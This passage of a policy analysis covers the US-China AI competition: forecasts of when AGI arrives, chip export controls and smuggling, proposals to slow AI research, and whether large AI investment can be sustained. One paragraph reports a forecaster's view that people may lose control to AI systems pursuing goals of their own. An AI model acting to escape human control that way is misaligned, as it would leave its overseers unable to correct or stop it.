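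Theft is a more immediate problem. Lifland and colleagues expect automated research in 2027, and think China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, makes a similar argument in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He wants laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the system partway through the takeoff, and American laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. This is a problem for the argument that a lead buys time to be careful.

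Physical work is also slow. Chip factories take years to build, and an army has to manufacture a new weapon, test it and train people to use it. Better AI would speed up some of this, but the speedup would have to be very large for the work to fit within a lead of 7 or even 20 months. A nuclear-armed rival could also threaten retaliation however far behind it was in AI. To escape that threat, the leader would need to disable the rival's weapons with a method it had never been able to test fully.

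Hacking needs no new factories, so it is the most likely way for a short lead to matter. Recent events suggest how brief such a lead can be. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws. By mid-August, after the release of the Chinese model GLM 5.3, Chinese companies were building a similar arrangement for their own defenders. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, described this on the podcast Faster, Please! that month. The United States had gained about four months, which is useful for spying but falls far short of global dominance.

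The country that reaches the threshold first may not end up in control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks that unless companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to AI systems with goals of their own within a couple of years. If he is right, a faster American takeoff would leave neither country in control.

### Does first place matter less than wide use?

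In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that industrial revolutions shifted power toward the countries that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, most widely, whoever invented them. The more familiar explanation is that a country comes to dominate a new, fast-growing industry, profits while rivals lack the technology, and turns that wealth into power. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies bring bigger gains, but they raise productivity only as they spread through many industries, which takes decades.

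Ding's best example is the late nineteenth century. Germany led the world in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. American firms used machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and American colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could adapt these methods to each trade. A century later, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. But the United States spread computers through more of its economy and trained more software engineers, and Japan did not overtake it.

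For AI, this favours training millions of people to use good models over having the best model a few months early. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a committee of the House of Representatives in April 2026 that China has chosen roughly this course. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), he says that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, science, education and government services, and are not aiming for AGI. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI, but Chan thinks the industry as a whole is competing instead on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

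Chan told the committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI." But China is also competing in open models and robotics. Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, and the American company Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a main target of a new $138 billion state-guided investment fund.

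China's plans may not succeed. Ding's earlier research found that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, which he called a diffusion deficit. Chan lists shortages of chips and capital among the reasons for China's approach. A country with enough of both to compete at the frontier might choose differently, so Chinese policy is weak evidence about whether the threshold matters.

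A larger problem for the adoption view is that its historical cases took decades. Electric motors could not redesign factories or train the workers who used them, but AI that matched experts in every field could do much of the work of fitting itself into a business, so it might spread faster than any earlier technology. People would still have to change laws, replace machines and decide whom to trust. Ding's argument is therefore strongest if AI remains a tool that needs skilled users, and an early takeoff of the kind Erdil describes would weaken it most.

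### Use at scale needs compute too

Fedasiuk accepts that adoption matters but argues that it also depends on compute. He says that models are getting cheaper to run, but that a country still needs cheap energy and "tons of devices that turn electricity into tokens" (the fragments of text that models process) to get the most out of them.

The national figures support him. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and China has about four times as many people, so the United States has nearly 30 times as much compute per person. If AI workers become as useful as human ones, China could run far fewer of them than the United States. By Chan's figures, Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

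China can close some of this gap with more efficient models. Several store their numbers in four bits, which saves memory but lowers quality somewhat. China can also win users abroad without supplying the chips, since anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machines.

This reply supports investing in compute more than it supports investing early. A country can add chips for hospitals and factories as those customers start paying, much as it adds power stations. Lead times mean it has to plan a few years ahead, but it has no reason to build far ahead of demand unless demand is going to jump suddenly, as believers in a threshold expect.

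### How much military power comes from frontier compute?

Gupta and Reddie argue in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that American policy wrongly treats the danger of an AI system as proportional to the compute used to train it. Some systems with military uses don't need a giant data centre. Ukraine's army uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models. These models run on small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, each with roughly a fourteenth of the power of an H200 chip. Someone in China has also assembled a dataset called Zhousidun for training another such system, which would pick out radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

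For such weapons, the scarce inputs are good battlefield data, engineers who understand the task, and factories that can make the drones. Gupta and Reddie also point out that Chinese companies trained strong general models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules of the time. They would judge a system by its intended use and by tests of the harm it can do, and they would consider data and algorithms as well as chips.

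Gupta and Reddie's examples make it hard to believe that a country short of frontier compute would be helpless in a war, but they don't show that frontier compute adds little. Gupta and Reddie themselves count the ability to find unknown software flaws as a weapon, and the top American models scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3 in government hacking tests. Stronger models and more chips to run them may also help with planning a campaign, searching intelligence records and designing new weapons, though there is little public evidence on those uses.

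A lead in compute probably gives some military advantages now, mostly in cyberspace, and could give much larger ones later. The idea that these would grow into an advantage no rival can offset is still a guess.

### When do forecasters expect it?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Earlier that year, his estimate was three to five years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he proposes is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

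His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower threshold, "minimal AGI", which he defines as an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. In an interview reported by The Decoder, Legg gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2028. In November 2026 he put the chance before 2028 at a provisional 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He expected full AGI, which would include exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

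*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, gives the latest dates. The panel polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

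| Forecaster | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | AI that can do most people's typical mental tasks | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | About 2028 or 2029 |
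| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI as the panel defines it | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | AGI as the panel defines it | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

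Some of these forecasts disagree less than they appear to, because they predict different things. A system that was excellent at AI research but very bad at accounting would meet Lifland and colleagues' definition of an AI researcher but fail LEAP's test of AGI. The LEAP medians in the table are also too early, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80 per cent likely. Allowing for the other 20 per cent moves the experts' median date to roughly the late 2050s.

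Different definitions cannot explain all of a 20-year gap, however. Recent results have impressed the optimists. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how AI went from barely solving school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel argues that AI should be even better suited to AI research than to mathematics, because laboratories care mainly about whether a method works, and persistent trial and error can find one without any new theory. But the experiments still require compute, whereas checking a proof requires very little, so the comparison with mathematics may overstate AI's prospects in research.

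LEAP's panel answered in April and May 2026, before most of these results. It expected that by the end of the year the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take an expert about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported just over three hours. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within 6 months took between 6 and 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast were stretched in the same proportion, AGI would arrive between about 2028 and 2035.

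Nearly everyone has moved their dates earlier. Even Erdil, whose timeline was 2045 or later when he appeared on *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* in April 2025, now has a median of 2040. But some of these changes rest on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues say their biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, and Patel cites the same report. If METR overestimated AI's part in Anthropic's acceleration, several forecasts are too early.

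### A threshold in 2028 or in 2045

These forecasts imply very different budgets. Kokotajlo gives an intelligence explosion more than a 50 per cent chance over the next three years, or about 21 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. Erdil's 10 to 20 per cent over the same period is about 3.5 to 7 per cent a year. LEAP's experts give AGI about a 20 per cent chance by 2039, or less than 2 per cent a year. At the illustrative break-even chance of 8 per cent a year, Kokotajlo's forecast easily justifies the spending, Erdil's falls a little short and LEAP's falls far short. If being late would cost $20 trillion instead of $5 trillion, the break-even chance drops to 2 per cent a year, and Erdil's forecast also justifies the spending.

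If the threshold comes in 2028, it is too late to start a chip factory. A country can do more by outbidding its rivals for the limited supply of chips, finishing data centres and protecting its models from theft. AI adoption would by then have had little time to change either economy.

If the threshold came in 2045, a stockpile of 2026 chips would be nearly worthless by then. If performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.4 each year, a dollar would buy about 600 times as much compute in 2045 as in 2026. Power lines, factories and trained engineers would last much better, and so would the habit of using AI well across the economy, which is Ding's point. China would also have 19 years to build its own chip industry. Chan notes that a laboratory in Shenzhen already has a prototype EUV machine, though commercial use is probably years away.

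New factories make the most sense if the date falls between the two. A factory started in December 2026 would open around 2031. That is too late for Kokotajlo's forecast but in time for Legg's full AGI, which would come between about 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028.

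## Can export controls preserve a lead in chips until it matters?

A new chip factory takes four or five years to add anything to a country's lead, but an export rule can take effect the day the government publishes it. The case for early investment depends on how much more compute America has than China. Halving China's total would change that ratio as much as doubling America's, and would cost far less. People who want heavy spending on chips therefore tend to want strict export controls too. The controls would only have to last until the threshold is reached, but the US government has struggled to keep one policy in place for even a year.

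### Chips, tools and rented computers

American export controls generally require the seller to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, and rarely ban a sale outright. BIS almost always refuses a licence under a "presumption of denial", but a seller that meets certain conditions has a real chance under "case-by-case review". The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they apply to TSMC as well as Nvidia.

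The controls have covered both AI chips and the tools for making them since October 2022, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records. In December 2024, BIS extended them to more chipmaking equipment and some high-bandwidth memory. The controls on tools may matter most in the long run. According to McGuire, they have kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at the 7-nanometre generation of chip technology, while TSMC makes the best AI chips at 3 nanometres.

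Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent thousands of advanced chips in Malaysia that it couldn't import. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes most of that gap. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips they know will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

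The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on. American companies building there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also gives foreign factories fewer ways to show that a chip ordered by a Chinese designer is not a restricted AI chip.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance at one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s. Running at a quarter of their peak speed, these would take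 17 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But they could complete 10²⁴ operations in two months, and Barnett's trend implies that a typical algorithmic innovation will need that many in 2028.

The limit therefore stops a Chinese laboratory from training a frontier model at a rented site without a licence, but it still allows some research. A laboratory could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators, which would work well for running many small experiments but poorly for training one large model.

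### A policy that keeps changing

In September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist to affiliates of the companies on it, but six weeks later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese buyers, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026).

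BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It moved the H200 and weaker chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review, on several conditions. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received. An American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay any American order for advanced chips or divert factory capacity from American customers. This last condition addresses the complaint that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers. But the clause on diverted capacity covers only the factories that make processors, not those that make memory, which the H200 and B200 compete for. Protecting the memory supply for American orders therefore depends mainly on the clause on delays.

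BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If all of them were as powerful as an H200, they would have added over 40 per cent to China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. But the records list them as "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

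China was limiting the trade as well. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take some deliveries in August. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

Washington changed direction again in November. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule on rented computing, which suggests that the White House didn't trust the Commerce Department to handle the rule alone. Rhodium Group calls it the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term. By December, the United States was restricting the rental of H200 chips while still offering licences to sell them.

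### Where the chips get through

Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, shows how slowly Washington has responded.

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion that it was sending restricted chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and a month later Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. BIS did not blacklist the company until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia ended sales. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and that the listing then stalled for months even though Treasury Secretary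 Scott Bessent wanted action. BIS listed the company only after a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed's former chief executive. Huang resigned, returned 11 days later, and told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including a subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they would divert chips but did not say they had done so (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Investigations continue in Singapore and the United States (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). Whatever they find, a procedure that takes 17 months is a poor way to protect a lead of about seven months.

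The November measures had quicker effects. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects.

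Data centres that Chinese companies build in the United States remain a legal gap. BIS also exempts rented chips that run commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for social media users. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and owns China's best-equipped AI laboratory. To enforce the exemption, somebody will have to check what ByteDance's rented chips are doing.

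### What would strict enforcement achieve?

Rhodium Group compared two policies in December 2026. Under the transactional policy, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the administration and Congress withdraw the H200 licences and enforce the controls on renting and smuggling. In Rhodium's view, either policy first requires an end to smuggling and unregulated renting. Rhodium gives two results for 2030 because nobody knows how well China's own chip factories will do.

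The first column of figures below shows how much more compute there would be in the United States than Chinese companies could use anywhere. The other columns apply the earlier lag formula, assuming effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and the rough rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute.

| Policy and year | Compute gap | Implied lag | Implied advantage in research speed |
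|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, 2027 | 7 times | 7 months | 2.6 times |
| Strict, 2027 | 12 times | 9 months | 3.5 times |
| Transactional, 2030, weak Chinese chipmaking | 5 times | 6 months | 2.2 times |
| Transactional, 2030, strong Chinese chipmaking | 3 times | 4 months | 1.7 times |
| Strict, 2030, weak Chinese chipmaking | 17 times | 11 months | 4.1 times |
| Strict, 2030, strong Chinese chipmaking | 5 times | 6 months | 2.2 times |

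The lag and speed columns are rough because they treat each country as a single laboratory, but they suggest that strict enforcement would add only about two months to China's lag in 2027. The difference in research speed is larger, and it would matter more once AI systems were doing the research.

Rhodium's ratios imply that under the transactional policy, China would have 20 or 33 per cent as much compute as the United States in 2030, depending on whether its chipmaking succeeds. Under the strict policy, it would have 6 or 20 per cent. Successful chipmaking and access to American chips therefore each add about 14 percentage points. This assumes that the American total is the same in every scenario, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

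Other estimates of the effect are larger because they cover new chips instead of the whole stock. IFP estimated that if the United States had banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026, with no smuggling, it would have obtained 31 times as much new compute that year as China. If it had instead allowed sales of the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it would have obtained less than 4 times as much. If every American chip company had sold comparable products freely, China could have obtained slightly more new compute than the United States.

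Controls also raise prices. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 per cent more than it would without them. It also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. Spending four times as much, and getting 1.6 times as much compute for the same money, would give American companies 6.4 times as much compute, which is close to most estimates of the national ratio. On these figures, the United States would still buy four times as much without the controls if Chinese spending stayed the same. Chinese companies would probably spend more if they could buy the best chips freely, so this comparison understates the controls' effect. Still, the figures suggest that America's lead comes at least as much from its spending as from its export rules.

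Rhodium thinks Washington probably won't follow either policy consistently, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because the influence of technology executives in the White House is changing.

### Do controls push China to make its own chips?

Supporters of strict controls, including Anthropic, want to deny China foreign chips while it still can't make enough good ones of its own. Feith argues that the controls are already working, because Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

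Huang and his allies see self-improving AI as a normal step in the technology's development. In their view, tighter controls force Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, giving it the money and customers it needs to catch up. The United States loses sales and the power that comes from China's dependence on it.

The first part of this argument is plausible. A chip designer improves by selling chips, fixing what customers complain about and building up software, and Nvidia's absence leaves Huawei a protected market. But James reports that Chinese-made chips were taking over that market even as the H200s began to arrive, and Beijing itself was restricting the imports. A government that has decided to become self-reliant won't stop because Washington offers it older chips. Huang's side could fairly reply that the controls convinced Beijing to become self-reliant. Even if they did, a new licence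 is unlikely to win back Beijing's trust, since Washington has changed its policy so often.

Rhodium's scenarios allow a tougher test of the self-reliance argument. Suppose Huang is completely right, so that strict controls make Chinese chipmaking succeed and a transactional policy would have left it weak. The United States would then be five times ahead in 2030 under either policy, but its lead in 2027 would have been larger under the strict one. So even then, the argument doesn't show that strict controls would leave America with a smaller lead by 2030. The argument is stronger after 2030, because a China with a strong chip industry would keep growing and no American rule could stop it.

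Huang's second claim, about leverage, applies better to rented chips than to sold ones. An American cloud company can cut off a customer in an afternoon, but a chip sold to a Chinese data centre will work for years. The claim therefore supports the transactional policy that Rhodium describes, in which American companies keep the hardware, much more strongly than it supports H200 exports.

Critics of selling chips to China also worry that American companies could end up paying for the Chinese AI industry that replaces them, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. The article raises concerns about strictly denying them too, citing DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that Chinese developers can work around a shortage.

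### The answer depends on the date

The two sides disagree partly because they judge the controls over different periods. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the controls are meant to slow China's pursuit of advanced AI, and that semiconductors are only the means. By that standard, the controls could succeed even if China had an excellent chip industry in 2035, as long as the decisive events came first. Someone who cares mainly about who sells chips in 2035 would call the same outcome a failure.

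If the threshold comes in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, strict denial is clearly the better policy for keeping a lead. Chinese factories can't grow fast enough to fill the gap by then, and lost sales matter little compared with the stakes. If it comes in 2030, the result depends on how much those factories have grown, since strict denial could leave the United States 17 times ahead or only five. If it comes in the 2040s, as the LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters expect, China will have had about 20 years to replace everything Washington withheld. The United States would have given up sales and leverage for a lead that would probably be gone by the time it was needed.

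A government unsure of the date could combine the two policies by renting chips to Chinese companies now and cutting them off when the threshold is near, but it would have to recognise the threshold in time. Rhodium Group describes self-improvement as a spectrum, with laboratories already using AI for parts of the work, so there may be no obvious day to act. Officials would also have to act quickly, under pressure from American cloud companies that stood to lose the business, and the Megaspeed case gives little reason to expect that they would.

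Denying China chips also takes time to work. A Chinese laboratory loses access to rented chips when the contract ends, but chips already in China remain useful for about four years after their release. A government that expects the threshold in 2028 therefore gains much more from strict enforcement in early 2027 than from the same enforcement a year later.

### Can America slow down if China doesn't?

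In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that help build their successors. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* suggests that a laboratory should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh.

Two to four such waits would erase the United States' average lead of seven months if China kept working at full speed and gained nothing from American progress. According to Rhodium Group, anyone who agrees with Anthropic about the danger should conclude that America can safely slow down only if China does too. Strict export controls are one way to slow China down without its consent. People who fear fast AI progress therefore have a reason to support controls even if they have no interest in winning a race.

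The historian Hal Brands also thinks the United States can slow down without losing, but he would rely on restraint by both sides. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), he argues that a country considering a pause must make a serious effort to get China to reciprocate. Parrack's plan is less demanding, because the United States could keep its spare chips in reserve and speed up again if China moved. But it also assumes export controls mostly hold.

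An agreement will be hard to reach while one side is trying to keep the other behind. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress. To make that threat, the United States needs something left to withhold. If it has already cut off every chip it can, it has to offer to relax the controls instead, which the strongest supporters of strict controls would probably find hard to accept. China has called the American campaign for slower development a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

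American restraint could also slow China without any agreement, by leaving Chinese laboratories less to copy. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to start with rules at home and try to extend them abroad later. If Chinese developers depend less on copying, slowing them will depend more on chip controls.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejects Amodei's plan. He called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that an established company is shaping the rules to suit itself. He also presented Huang's brief removal from Nvidia as a victory for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies, according to Rhodium Group.

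Anthropic has a commercial interest in these rules as well as in chip controls, since a company of its size can pay for mandatory tests and inspectors more easily than a new one can. The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would delay Anthropic and a few other leaders while smaller companies caught up. Sacks's objection is a good reason to examine which companies each rule would burden. But it leaves open how dangerous self-improving AI would be, and if Amodei is right about that, the United States will need some way of slowing China regardless of who profits.

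## Can the spending last if the threshold comes late?

Investors have to stay patient for about two more years if AI starts to automate its own research in 2028, but if that takes until 2045, the industry will have to cover its costs from its own revenue long before then. In late 2026 the largest technology companies could still afford to keep building, but they were spending nearly all the cash their businesses produced, and OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing.

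### How much money is going in?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole year, which is more than CNAS counted in May for the four companies and Oracle combined.

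*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the five companies' 2026 spending at 2.4 per cent of American output, up from 0.6 per cent in 2022. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 per cent during the boom of the late 1990s. The 2026 figure slightly overstates AI investment in America, because the companies also build abroad and Amazon's total includes warehouses.

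The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the latest 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. So the companies are borrowing, and the Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers, the technology companies with the largest data centres, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). That is nearly two fifths of the five companies' capital spending, though the Bank may count a slightly different group.

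AI revenue is much smaller than this investment but has grown extremely fast. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Anthropic alone reached $81 billion by the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI was at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its target, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Global Times. Their combined revenue is about $131 billion, or a sixth of what the five companies are investing. The comparison is harsh because the equipment will earn money for several years and AI also brings in revenue through cloud services and advertising.

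Anthropic's growth has slowed too. Its annualized revenue more than tripled in the four months to April, then roughly doubled by the end of July and rose another 25% by the end of October. Even the slowest of these rates would multiply revenue by 2.4 in a year. But the company warns in its stock market filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

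Chinese spending is lower and harder to count. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, about what Amazon's cloud division spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Chinese companies together reportedly spent a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did.

### Can anything short of AGI justify it?

David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia Capital, argued in 2025 that only AGI could justify the data centres companies were proposing, with talk of 100 or even 250 gigawatts. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, he distinguished Microsoft and Amazon, which seemed to be building to sell AI that already worked, from Oracle, Meta and the data-centre company CoreWeave, which were going "all in" during a wave of debt-financed building. Cahn thought only a belief in AGI could explain the second group. He was surprised that these companies were spending more just as prominent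 researchers were pushing back their predicted dates for AGI.

Cahn also considered whether compute is worth stockpiling whatever happens. He called this idea tenuous because chips lose value so quickly, and he wondered how long investors would pay for a stockpile, or whether they knew they were paying for one.

Parts of Cahn's argument are now out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $17 billion in annualized revenue when he wrote, and they now have nearly eight times as much. Many forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did then. Amazon, which Cahn placed among the cautious companies, plans to spend $220 billion in a year, more than anyone else. But investment plans have grown too, so his question about how long investors will pay is still a good one.

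The opposite view is that companies are building for customers they already have. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and America, argues that the danger is too little supply, not a bubble. Amazon told investors in October that its cloud division could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald found that neither Amazon nor Alphabet mentioned superintelligence on their October calls, though executives may avoid the word because it makes an investment sound like a gamble. Anthropic has more than 1,900 customers who each brought in at least $1 million over the past year, and they are presumably paying for what its models can do now.

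High rents for chips show that chips are scarce, but they don't settle the dispute, because a laboratory that rents chips to develop its next model pushes up rents just as much as one that rents them to serve customers. Anthropic uses most of its compute for research and training, so much of the demand for chips comes from companies that are betting on future AI.

It would help to know how many chips are doing paid work, but companies rarely publish that. Contracts also make the number harder to estimate. Some of Anthropic's agreements require it to pay for a minimum amount of compute even if it uses less, so a data centre could be fully rented but partly idle.

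Revenue from final customers is the best test, because belief in AGI can't easily inflate it. If that revenue keeps at least doubling each year without a takeoff, the spending didn't depend on reaching a threshold. If it stalls and the builders keep building, Cahn was right. OpenAI's two flat months are a weak first sign of trouble, because Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, links the stall to one unpopular model, and some customers may have moved to Anthropic.

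### What would companies have to believe?

Jessica and Jonathan Wachter worked backwards from the investment to the beliefs that would make it sensible. In their model, the AI industry's output is

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

where K is its capital, such as chips and buildings, and z is its productivity. Companies add capital until the last dollar only just earns the return that investors require. The amount of capital they want then rises in proportion to z, so a company that suddenly wants three times as much capital must think z has tripled.

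The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If that was just enough to replace ageing equipment, and equipment loses 25 per cent of its value a year, they had $620 billion of capital. Between 2024 and 2027 they will have invested about $2,452 billion. The implied jump in productivity is

(2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The 0.75 is the share of the old capital that survives the first year. The 1.75 covers building the new stock once and then replacing a quarter of it in each of the next three years. The total includes an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, since none of the companies had given a formal forecast. If 2027 spending only matched 2026 spending, the jump would be about 2.4.

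Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require 15 per cent a year after inflation. Each dollar of capital therefore has to earn 40 cents a year, 15 for investors and 25 to replace what wears out or becomes obsolete. After the jump, the companies want about $1.67 trillion of capital, which would have to earn roughly $667 billion a year after running costs. If investors required 8 per cent and equipment lost only 15 per cent a year, the same investment would still have to earn about $500 billion.

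If OpenAI and Anthropic were the only customers, and passed every dollar they earned to the owners of the data centres, their revenue would have to grow fivefold to reach $667 billion. At Anthropic's recent growth rate, that would take a little under two years. At 50 per cent growth a year, it would take four years, about as long as a chip stays at the frontier.

Customers also have to gain more than they pay. If AI sellers kept a third of the savings they created, they would have to save customers $2 trillion a year to collect $667 billion. That is equal to about 14 per cent of all American wages, though many of the customers are abroad, which makes the target somewhat easier to reach. A third would be a very high share by historical standards. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations.

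The model then includes the possibility that AI productivity jumps by the same factor again. It assigns a 50 per cent chance to another jump in each of 2029 and 2030, simply because that probability represents the greatest uncertainty.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Assumed chance | Addition to American output | AI's share of output | Investment each year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
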